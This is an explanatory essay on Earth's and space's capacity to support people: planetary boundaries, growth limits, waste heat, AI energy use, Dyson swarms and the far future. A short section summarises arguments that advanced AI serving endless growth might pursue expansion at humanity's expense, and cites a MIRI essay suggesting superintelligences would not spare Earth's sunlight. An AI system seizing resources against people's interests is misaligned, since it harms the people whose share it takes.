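With enough energy and materials, everyone could have good food, medical care, a comfortable home, security against bad luck, and almost anything a factory can make. That may be most of what the majority of people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey want, although their answers imply a standard of living far above today's average. Everyone could also have friends, games and projects, which depend more on other people and free time than on resources.

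Only some people can have a famous beach, an original painting or a top rank at any one time, though more can if they take turns. Even in a very rich world, people who badly want one of these may be disappointed.

Nobody could satisfy a wish for as many happy minds as possible, because there would always be room for another. Two rivals who each sought safety by being stronger than the other could not both succeed. Wants like these could most reduce what is left for everyone else. A few machine owners with unlimited wants could use up a surplus large enough to satisfy all other people.

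## Can the Earth supply enough without being ruined?

The world now uses about 20 terawatts of primary energy. Giving ten billion people a decent life would take less than that, and having them all live as people do in rich countries would take about five times as much. Many ecologists doubt that the planet can bear even today's economy for long, while many economists and engineers think it could support a far larger one. They disagree partly because ecologists mostly look at damage to air, water and living things, and economists mostly look at the prices of things people buy.

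### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 a group led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on how far people can safely alter the climate, the oceans, fresh water, forests and other natural systems. The benchmark is the Holocene, the mild and stable period of about 11,700 years in which farming and cities developed. For each system, researchers choose one or two measurable quantities and set the boundary where they judge that the risk of serious damage begins to rise. A second line marks where high risk begins.

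The latest Planetary Health Check (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists four in the high-risk zone: climate, the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and synthetic substances such as plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are past their boundaries but not yet at high risk. According to idw's German press notice *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), pressure on all seven is at a record level, and only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade.

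Some of the overshoots are large. Globaia (2026), a website that presents the readings, puts carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million, against a boundary of 350. Farming adds 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, against a boundary of 62 million.

Critics have disputed the idea of a global limit. In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions, argued in *Planetary Boundaries* that six of the nine systems have no global threshold at which they start to behave differently. Too much fertiliser creates dead zones in some coastal seas, but many African farms would produce more food if they used more of it, and using less there would not clean up a polluted river elsewhere. Within ecology, Montoya (2018) similarly found no support in theory or data for a level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop working.

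The framework's defenders replied in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) that they had never equated a boundary with a tipping point. This answers the charge of bad science but also makes the boundaries less decisive. If a boundary marks rising risk, its position depends partly on how much risk people will accept, and crossing it does not show that food or water is about to run out.

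The Breakthrough Institute also pointed out that human welfare had improved for decades while most ecosystems declined. But ecological decline can take time to harm people, and growth has been an inefficient way to help the poor. Fanning and Raworth (2025) found in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* that world output more than doubled between 2000 and 2022 while deprivation fell only modestly.

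Estimates of what climate damage will cost vary widely. In *Post-growth*, a review by leading critics of economic growth, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) describe a projection from the economist William Nordhaus's climate model in which 4.3°C of warming by 2100 costs only 4.3 per cent of output, in an economy 7.8 times larger than in 2015. They object that this leaves out abrupt changes in the climate, and cite a newer estimate of 12 per cent for each extra degree. They also cite an estimate that a 19 per cent loss is already unavoidable, but *Nature* retracted that study in December 2025 because of problems with its data. Even four successive losses of 12 per cent would leave Nordhaus's economy of 2100 more than four times larger than that of 2015. But this is reassuring only if the economy grows as projected and people who lose their harvests can still afford food.

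PIK's *How the world can develop without ruining itself* (2025) describes a modelled scenario that combines strict climate policy with less meat, half as much food waste, and more careful use of water and fertiliser. By 2050 the planet would be about as healthy as in 2015 in almost every respect, and it would keep recovering after that. But the climate, the nutrient cycles and the living world would still be past their boundaries in 2100.

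None of those measures requires technology much beyond today's. Farming causes most of the damage to land, fresh water and nutrient cycles, so using electricity and microbes to make food could reduce that damage much further. Most farmland could then return to forest, if its owners had no other use for it.

### The Limits to Growth

The best-known forecast of ecological collapse is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book based on a computer model called World3. The model links population, food, industry, resources and pollution. In its "standard run", industry grows and uses up the richest ores and fuels. Extracting what remains takes a growing share of machinery and investment, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories. Industry then shrinks, as do the farming and health care that depend on it, and eventually the population falls.

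Doubling the resources in the model delays the collapse but does not prevent it, because growth continues until pollution builds up enough to damage harvests and health.

The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes Gaya Herrington's comparison of the model with data up to 2019. The data best fitted the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid innovation, in which welfare declines only moderately. The worst fit was a scenario in which people deliberately stop industrial growth and stay well off. Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within two decades.

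The match is weak evidence for that claim, because the scenarios hardly differ on several variables until after 2020. A model can therefore fit the data up to 2019 and still be wrong about what comes next. Kallis and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the book, likewise warn that fitting a fairly stable period does not show that a collapse will come by any particular date.

World3 is also very coarse. The University of Leeds' *Limits To Growth* notes that the model has no geography and does not separate rich people from poor ones. It quotes the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who thought it made no sense to lump together oil, which is limited but replaceable, and phosphate rock, which is irreplaceable but immensely plentiful.

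Economists thought the book's main omission was the effect of prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more, and invent substitutes. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, saw the book as the latest episode in a cycle of pessimism going back to Malthus. He estimated that limits on land and resources slow growth by around a quarter of a percentage point a year, much less than technology adds. The book's defenders answer that past innovation doesn't guarantee future innovation, and that this process doesn't work for resources that have no price.

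### A bet on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If their combined price rose faster than inflation over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

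Simon was partly lucky with his dates. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski re-ran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Kallis and colleagues show that the real price of metals and minerals fell for much of the late twentieth century, rose after 2001, and by 2022 was at its highest in 62 years.

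Simon's followers answer that people's incomes matter as well as prices. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, in *The Simon Abundance Index* (2018), measured how long an average person had to work to buy each of 50 commodities. Between 1980 and 2017 the commodities' average price fell by 36 per cent after inflation, while the working time needed to buy them fell by 65 per cent. Working time fell further than prices because pay rose. If machines pushed wages down, a worker would have to work longer to buy the same copper, even if mines produced more of it than ever.

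Ehrlich tried to move the argument from materials to the environment. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide levels in the air. Simon refused, saying he would bet on human welfare but not on the physical state of the planet. He would have lost on temperature and carbon dioxide. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so unless governments charge for emissions, the buildup of carbon dioxide doesn't raise any price and gives buyers no reason to look for substitutes for fossil fuels.

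### Sunlight and what it could replace

About 27,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's land, which is more than 1,300 times the energy people now use. Solar power is also one of the cheapest ways to make electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of power from new large solar farms fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023.

Solar farms would need a large area, but the land is available. Counting the gaps between rows of panels, a typical farm might deliver 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over the year. At that rate, the 5 to 7 terawatts for decent living would take 500,000 to 700,000 square kilometres, an area between the sizes of Spain and Texas. Powering a rich-country life for ten billion people would take about 10 million square kilometres, which is slightly more than the Sahara but less than half the land needed to give everyone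 a decent life with today's diets and methods.

Ecologists reply that an economy run on clean energy can still do harm. It still needs copper for wires, and an electric bulldozer can clear a forest as well as a diesel one. Kallis and colleagues cite models based on World3 in which some critical metals become scarce in the second half of this century. They accept that such models may miss breakthroughs that high prices encourage.

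With enough energy, though, people can get around many other shortages by removing salt from seawater, mining poorer ores and recovering metals from waste. Even Pueyo (2018), a strong critic of endless growth, expects in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that extremely advanced technology could turn the various resource limits into a single limit on energy. Extinct species would be an exception for anyone who values the animals themselves and not just the products people get from them.

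### Growth without more materials

Economists call it decoupling when output grows faster than resource use or pollution. Decoupling is relative if resource use rises more slowly than output, and absolute if it falls while output rises. Absolute decoupling would also have to be fast enough to bring the world back inside the planetary boundaries.

Kallis and colleagues report that material use often grows more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling), but that nobody has found a sustained fall in material use while the economy grows (absolute decoupling). Countries that seem to use less material as they grow richer often import more goods, so the mining and farming happen abroad. Office work may do little environmental damage directly, but office workers may spend their salaries on material goods such as cars.

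The rebound effect is another reason. When a factory makes something with half the energy, the product becomes cheaper, so people buy more of it and spend what they save on other things. If this extra consumption uses all the energy saved, the rebound is 100 per cent. Kallis and colleagues cite estimates of 78 to 101 per cent for energy in the United States, Britain and several other European countries. Rebound should weaken once people have as much of something as they want, since few people would light their homes twice as brightly because electricity became cheaper, but it may not weaken for owners who want to keep building.

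Carbon emissions are easier to decouple from economic growth than material use is, because solar panels can replace a coal plant without anyone using less electricity. Between 2005 and 2015, several rich countries cut their emissions while their economies grew, even counting the emissions from making their imports. But growth was slow in those years. According to a study that Kallis and colleagues cite, Britain would need to cut emissions by 10 per cent a year and Sweden by 12 per cent, about twice what they had planned, to stay within a fair share of what the Paris climate agreement allows.

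Past decoupling is a weak guide to what is possible, because few governments have put a high price on carbon, let alone on materials. Where governments have regulated a pollutant firmly, this has often worked. Sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen in rich countries, and the ozone layer began to heal after a treaty banned the chemicals that were destroying it. Economies kept growing in both cases.

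### Waste heat

Even a perfectly clean economy would warm the planet if its energy use kept growing. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a car or a computer. Today this heat adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, far less than the 3.1 watts per square metre that Globaia attributes to greenhouse gases.

The effect of growth on temperature follows from two formulas. Write *q* for the waste heat per square metre after *t* years and *g* for the yearly growth rate:

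*q* = 0.04 × (1 + *g*)^*t*.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and has to radiate the same amount back into space. If people add *q*, it must radiate that as well, and the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If the greenhouse effect stays as it is, the average surface temperature in kelvin is

*T* = 288 × (1 + *q*/240)^(1/4).

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, because that rate multiplies it by ten every century. After 200 years, waste heat reaches 4 watts per square metre, about the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The formula gives a little over 1°C of warming, but the true figure would be nearer 3°C because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The formula gives 11°C of warming after 300 years,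 and an average surface temperature of 100°C, the boiling point of water, after about 410 years.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Waste heat matches a doubling of CO₂ | Surface reaches 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 460 years | about 940 years |
| 2.3% | about 200 years | about 410 years |
| 10% | about 48 years | about 98 years |
| 30% | about 18 years | about 36 years |

Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam reached a similar result with more detailed models in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). They found that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its inhabitants' energy use grew by around 1 per cent a year.

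Neither fusion nor solar power beamed from space would remove the limit, because both add heat that the Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they can't deliver more energy than falls on them. If energy demand grew by 2.3 per cent a year, within about 250 years it would exceed the output of 20-per-cent-efficient panels covering all the land on Earth.

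Murphy also argues that if energy use levelled off while the economy kept growing, spending on energy would become an ever smaller share of income, until one person could afford to buy the entire supply, which he finds absurd. His argument depends on energy staying cheap. If the supply were fixed and people still wanted more, the price would rise as they got richer, and the owners of the energy would collect the increase as rent. The economy could keep growing in value, but people who owned no energy might not benefit.

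Energy use doesn't have to keep growing for centuries, and energy use per person has been flat or falling in many rich countries. If ten billion people lived as people in rich countries do, they would produce about 0.2 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, a small fraction of the heating that greenhouse gases cause now. Waste heat therefore hardly limits what unenhanced humans can have, but it does limit how many machines can run alongside them on the same planet. Energy use could reach that limit within decades if AI made it grow by 10 or 30 per cent a year.

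### What AI uses now

AI currently uses a small share of the world's resources. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world total, and AI accounted for only part of this. The data centres' average power use was 47 gigawatts, about as much as the bodies of 470 million people use. The agency expected data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as much energy as the bodies of more than a billion people use in a year.

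It also estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres a year from rivers, lakes and wells, most of it for farming. A large data centre can still strain the water supply of a town in a dry region.

The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated the 2025 emissions from AI alone at 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at most about 0.2 per cent of the world's emissions from energy. The range is wide because technology companies publish little about how much of their computing is for AI.

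AI could prevent more emissions than it causes. The International Energy Agency calculated that if industries widely adopted existing AI tools, for example to run power grids and factories more efficiently, they could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent by 2035. That is several times what it expected all data centres to emit. But it warned that industries might not adopt the tools this widely, and that rebound, where greater efficiency leads people to use more, could cancel some of the savings. New inventions might matter more. An AI that designed much cheaper batteries or a practical way to make food without farmland would ease the pressure on several planetary boundaries at once.

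*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of accounting misses the main danger. More than 80 per cent of the studies it cites describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, but most cover particular uses and leave out AI's effect on the size of the economy. If AI makes every factory twice as efficient and the economy ten times larger, resource use rises fivefold.

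### Advanced AI in an economy that has to grow

O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to aim for well-being within planetary boundaries instead of higher output. They argue that developing AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would in effect train it to pursue growth, perhaps at humanity's expense. This argument is weaker than their point about rebound, because a company that wants profit may train an AI to obey its customers, and the AI need not care about growth for its own sake.

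In Pueyo's version, superintelligence does just what firms ask of it, and governments hardly restrain markets. A firm can reinvest what is left of its output after wages, taxes, payments to its owners and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Firms that reinvest more grow faster and displace the others. Competition therefore favours firms that pay people as little as possible and put every saving into expansion, whatever anyone intended. If technology made these firms extremely efficient, they would use the saved energy to grow until they met a limit such as waste heat. Pueyo thinks even shareholders could lose out, since a firm that paid them nothing would outgrow one that paid dividends.

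Pueyo's conclusion depends heavily on assuming that governments stay weak. In practice, governments tax firms and ban some kinds of pollution, and shareholders can replace managers who stop paying them. But Pueyo is right that efficiency alone can't protect people, because it makes each unit of energy more useful to both humans and machines, and whoever expands fastest takes the larger share.

O'Neill and colleagues propose countering rebound with a cap on total resource use. Under a cap, a more efficient machine can still make people better off, but nobody can use the savings to mine more or produce more heat. They also want AI systems to satisfice, which means stopping once a result is good enough, instead of maximising.

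A cap on waste heat could leave people with plenty of energy. If governments limited waste heat to 1 watt per square metre, the world could use about 510 terawatts, 25 times as much as now. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be 51 kilowatts each, five times what a person in a rich country uses today. The waste heat would warm the planet by somewhat less than 1°C, so governments would probably want to deal with greenhouse gases first. They would also have to enforce the limit on every country and every owner of machines, because anyone who ignored it could outgrow those who obeyed. Unless the rules reserved a share for people, machines could use nearly all of this energy.

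## What could space supply, and for how long?

Waste heat limits how much energy people and machines can use on the Earth, but a factory orbiting the Sun can radiate its heat into space without warming the Earth. Moving heavy industry and data centres off the planet would therefore leave more room for the people on it. Space also holds so much energy and material that the harder problems are building the machinery to use them and making the supply last.

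### The sunlight that misses the Earth

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. That is roughly 20 megawatts for every living person, or 2,000 times what an average person in a rich country uses. People can't take much of it without harm, because crops, forests and the weather depend on it.

But nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a tiny disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. Its share of the light is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

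π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10.

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay on whether a superintelligence would leave the Earth its sunlight, gives the same number.

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Ten billion people living as people do in rich countries would use about one part in four trillion of that. The philosopher Toby Ord extends the comparison to other stars and galaxies in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and the table uses rounded figures from that paper.

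| Source | Total power | Share for each of 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10^17 watts | 20 megawatts |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 watts | 40,000 terawatts |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 watts | the light of 10 Suns |
| All the galaxies still within reach | 4 × 10^46 watts | the light of 10 billion Suns |

Materials are plentiful too. The asteroid belt contains about 240 million tonnes of matter for each of ten billion people, and a decent life requires about 43 tonnes of material in use at any one time. The belt is mostly rock and metal. Nitrogen, which people need for air and protein, is scarcer there.

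### Building a Dyson swarm

Capturing much of the Sun's light would require a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how machines could build one from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. That is enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, and a mirror can be far thinner.

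The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use the power to dig up material, throw it into space and turn it into collectors, which would beam back power for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material. They also assume that half of the material is usable and that each load takes five years to become a working collector.

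With these numbers, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in a year to build about 130 more square kilometres, or some 670 in five years. Six five-year rounds of growth at that rate would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation takes 31 years, and most of Mercury is used up in the last four.

The plan does not depend much on the exact numbers. If lifting the material took ten times as much energy, each round would multiply the area by 67 instead of 670, and the job would still take less than 50 years. But the plan requires machines that can mine, refine, manufacture and copy themselves, which nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg expect them to be possible within the next few millennia, since living cells already copy themselves. AGI would supply much of what is missing, because robots that can do every job can also build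 more robots. Engineers would still have to solve problems such as how to cool Mercury's core while taking it apart.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, collectors with a total area slightly larger than Belgium could power ten billion people's lives at rich-country living standards, so almost all of a complete swarm would serve other purposes.

### Homes for ordinary bodies

A solar collector works in a vacuum, but unenhanced people need air, water, warmth, food and protection from radiation. They probably also need something close to normal gravity, because months of weightlessness weaken astronauts' bones and muscles. A habitat could imitate gravity by spinning, which would press people against the outer wall as if it were a floor.

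In 1975 a NASA study group designed a space habitat for 10,000 people in the shape of a spinning ring. It would weigh about 10 million tonnes, nearly all radiation shielding. That is 1,000 tonnes per person, more than twenty times the material that supports a decent life on Earth. Even so, habitats of this kind for ten billion people would use about 1/240,000 of the asteroid belt's mass.

It is less certain that people could live in space habitats permanently. Nobody has given birth in space, and nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy in a spinning habitat. Sealed environments are also hard to keep stable. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a closed glass complex in Arizona, for two years. Microbes in the soil used up so much oxygen that the managers had to pump more in. Space mining has barely begun. The largest asteroid sample a spacecraft had brought to Earth by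 2023 weighed about 120 grams.

Many people would probably rather stay on Earth. They could still benefit from factories in space, which would supply them with goods while keeping the heat and pollution of manufacturing off the planet.

### Other stars and galaxies

The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to get there. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away.

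Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending machines first. Their probe carries a 30-gram device that lands on an asteroid, builds copies of itself and eventually makes whatever its designers planned. They calculate that six hours or less of the Sun's output could launch probes towards every galaxy within range. The probes could reach 116 million bright galaxies at half the speed of light, and about 4 billion at 99 per cent. Ord puts the number at 20 billion for a signal at the speed of light.

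The number of galaxies within reach is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Nothing sent from here today could ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About three more galaxies pass out of reach every year, which is only one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord points out that a delay of a million years would put only one part in 5,000 out of reach. People could therefore spend a very long time deciding how to share space out before the supply shrank noticeably.

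None of these small probes carries a human being. Ord thinks journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, time on board passes about seven times more slowly, but the trip to Andromeda would still take some 350,000 years by the ship's clocks. A probe might instead carry frozen embryos for machines to raise on arrival, though nobody knows whether the embryos or the machines would survive the trip. Distant galaxies could in principle house a great many unenhanced humans, but they would do very little for people already living here.

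### When the stars go out

People who wanted to live indefinitely would eventually have to deal with changes in the Sun. It grows roughly 10 per cent brighter every billion years, and in about a billion years the Earth will probably be too hot to keep its oceans. A sunshade in space could prevent this. One that blocked a tenth of the sunlight would be about the size of Russia, which is tiny compared with a Dyson swarm. In roughly five billion years the Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core and begin to swell into a red giant, and people would have to move much further away.

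Other stars will last longer. Ord reports that new stars will keep forming for somewhere between 1 and 100 trillion years, and that the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. The physicist Freeman Dyson, after whom the swarm is named, estimated in *Time Without End* (1979) that even the longest-lived stars would be cold after about 10^14 years. By 10^15 years, passing stars would have pulled most planets out of their orbits, and by 10^19 years most stars would have drifted out of their galaxies.

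What happens to matter after that depends on whether protons, which are part of every atom, last forever. Dyson assumed they do, in which case solid objects could survive for an extremely long time. Many later theories predict that protons slowly decay. Physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, which puts the average lifetime of a proton above about 10^34 years. If protons do decay, people's bodies, habitats and fuel will all eventually fall apart.

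### How long would stored fuel last?

The end of starlight need not be the end of energy. Stars burn hydrogen far faster than people would need to, so someone could store it and burn it slowly. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy. For hydrogen equal to the Sun's mass, 2 × 10^30 kilograms, Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*² gives

*E* = 0.007 × (2 × 10^30) × (3 × 10^8)² ≈ 1.3 × 10^45 joules.

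Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each need 10^14 watts, so the fuel would last

1.3 × 10^45 / 10^14 = 1.3 × 10^31 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^23 years.

That is about 30 trillion times the present age of the universe. If people used only the 100 watts their bodies need and somehow turned all the fuel into food, the supply would last a hundred times longer.

The real Sun provides a check on this figure. It gives off 3.8 trillion times as much power as these people would use, so by the same calculation it should burn for about 100 billion years. Astronomers expect it to last about 10 billion years in its present form, which is consistent because it burns only about a tenth of its hydrogen in that time.

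The engineering is much less certain than the arithmetic. A ball of hydrogen heavier than about 8 per cent of the Sun would start fusing by itself and become a star, so people would have to store the fuel in at least thirteen separate pieces. Nobody knows how to build a reactor that fuses ordinary hydrogen. Even in the Sun's core, the reaction is so slow that each cubic metre produces only a few hundred watts. People might instead keep a series of very small stars or drop matter into a black hole. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, about eight times the energy that fusion releases from the same mass.

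Recycling would also have to be almost perfect. A person using 10 kilowatts would burn only half a gram of hydrogen a year. If their habitat leaked one gram of air per person per year, the leaks would add up to twice the mass of the Sun over 4 × 10^23 years. A real society would probably run short of matter before energy, unless it kept collecting more matter.

People could collect more hydrogen. An amount weighing as much as 100 billion Suns, roughly the mass of the Milky Way's stars, would extend the time to 4 × 10^34 years. By then, proton decay might matter more than the fuel supply. All these figures assume a constant population of ten billion, and even slow growth would shorten these times drastically.

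### Thinking ever slower

Any store of fuel would eventually run out at a steady rate of use, but Dyson's lectures suggested that beings that can slow down could avoid this.

He began with a hypothesis: if someone copied a living creature to run at half its temperature, the copy would feel the same from the inside but would do everything at half speed. Each thought would also use half as much energy, because the least energy it takes to process information is proportional to temperature. With *T* for temperature,

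thoughts per second ∝ *T*, and power ∝ *T*².

Suppose a society has the same number of thoughts in every era but halves its temperature from one era to the next. If the first era takes one unit of energy, the second takes half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two units, even if the eras go on forever. Each era lasts longer than the one before, but the society's members wouldn't notice.

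Cold objects are bad at getting rid of heat, however. The most heat a society can radiate falls as *T*³, which is faster than the heat it produces, so below some temperature it would begin to warm up. Dyson's answer was hibernation. The society would be awake for a fraction of the time proportional to *T* and would keep radiating heat while it slept. If its temperature falls with time *t* as *t*^(−*p*), then

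total thoughts ∝ ∫ *t*^(−2*p*) d*t*, which is infinite if *p* is at most 1/2;

total energy ∝ ∫ *t*^(−3*p*) d*t*, which is finite if *p* is greater than 1/3.

With any value of *p* between a third and a half, life could therefore continue forever on a finite amount of energy. Dyson chose 3/8 and calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could think forever on 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

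Dyson wrote before astronomers found, in 1998, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and pushes galaxies apart. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman 2000) showed that Dyson's scheme fails if dark energy stays constant. In such a universe, every observer is surrounded by a horizon that gives off extremely faint radiation at a fixed temperature, which Ord puts at about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. A society can't get colder than that without running a refrigerator, which uses energy. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

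Krauss and Starkman also doubted that the scheme would work in any other expanding universe. They argued that a sleeping society needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks. A society made of a finite amount of matter can also be in only a finite number of states, so it would eventually have to repeat itself or stop. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that the limit on states applies to digital computers and that analogue ones might avoid it. But according to the same account, his scheme does not work if the acceleration continues.

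### Why an ordinary body could not use the scheme

An unenhanced person would gain nothing from this scheme even if Dyson were right. A human body has to stay at about 310 degrees above absolute zero and needs 100 watts however cold the universe gets, so a person can't think at half speed for a quarter of the power. Each waking hour takes the same energy in the far future as it does today, so living forever would take an infinite amount of energy.

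Freezing people and reviving them later, if medicine ever made that possible, would spread the same number of waking hours over more centuries. Dyson accepted that if conscious life can't move beyond flesh and blood, it can last only as long as there are warm places with liquid water and fresh energy. Since a galaxy has a finite supply of energy, he concluded that such life must end.

Digital minds might get much more out of a store of fuel than people could, since people need to eat now. Ord explains that a computer could perform far more calculations with the same energy by waiting until the universe is colder.

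Krauss and Starkman still thought that creatures with a metabolism like ours could in principle live for more than 10^50 years, unless something such as proton decay stopped them first. Under known physics, unenhanced humans could therefore survive for an extremely long time, but not forever.

### What new physics could change

Physicists may be wrong that dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars to measure how the universe's expansion has changed, and its results suggest that dark energy may be weakening. The Czech article *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, from Centrum.cz, reports that DESI's data alone differ from a constant dark energy by 2.3 standard deviations. Combining them with other measurements raises this to between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which supernovae are included.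 Physicists usually want 5 before they call something a discovery.

This year's evidence is mixed. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a new catalogue of exploding stars that also suggests dark energy is changing. *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (Space Daily, 2026) reports another result that moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. DESI's analysis of its full map should come out in 2027.

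Dyson's scheme might still work if dark energy faded slowly but never disappeared. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, show that the horizon's temperature would then keep falling, in many cases fast enough for a society to keep cooling with it. Ord more cautiously suggests that the scheme might work only if the expansion stopped accelerating. Even in Freese and Kinney's scenario, a society could store only a finite number of memories, so they conclude that no individual could be immortal, though life as a whole might be.

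Fading dark energy could also shorten the time available. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) reports that some of the new data suggest a remote possibility of a Big Crunch, in which the universe stops expanding and collapses. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted one such model to the measurements and got a total lifespan of 33 billion years, which would leave about 19 billion. Almost all of a fuel supply that could last 10^23 years would then go unused. Dyson saw no way to escape a collapsing universe, except perhaps by breaking part of it open.

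For unenhanced humans to live for ever, new physics would have to provide unlimited energy, not just a colder universe. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe. Ord mentions a possible exception. If someone found a way to extract useful energy from dark energy, the supply would grow without limit as space expanded. Krauss and Starkman mention another, creating new universes and perhaps moving matter or information into them, but they call this vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss.

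## Would growing numbers of people and machines use up the surplus?

Hydrogen weighing as much as the Sun could keep ten billion people in comfort for 4 × 10^23 years, but only if the population never grew. If it grew by just 1 per cent a year, within about 3,000 years it would need more energy than a star gives off.

### The arithmetic of growth

The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Sun gives off 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, it will equal the Sun's entire output after

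ln(1.9 × 10^13) / ln(1.01) ≈ 3,100 years.

At 10 per cent a year, this takes about 320 years. Greater efficiency would not delay it for long. If engineers cut the energy needed for everything to a tenth, growth of 1 per cent a year would cancel the saving in 231 years.

Other stars don't help for long either. Another 2,550 years of 1 per cent growth would multiply energy use by about 100 billion, which would take all the light of the Milky Way. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so nobody could have reached most of it by then. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so after *t* years they can have filled at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. Its volume is proportional to *t*³, so it grows by a fraction 3/*t* each year, which is 1 per cent after 300 years and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If energy use kept growing by any constant percentage, however small,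 it would eventually exceed the supply within reach.

Growth in energy use therefore has to end. This would do no harm if a modest number of people and machines were then sharing a great deal of energy. In the Malthusian case, their number keeps growing until each has barely enough.

### Will there be more people?

For the next century or two, the human population looks more likely to shrink than to grow rapidly. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) projects that the population will rise from nearly 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly. The United Nations puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

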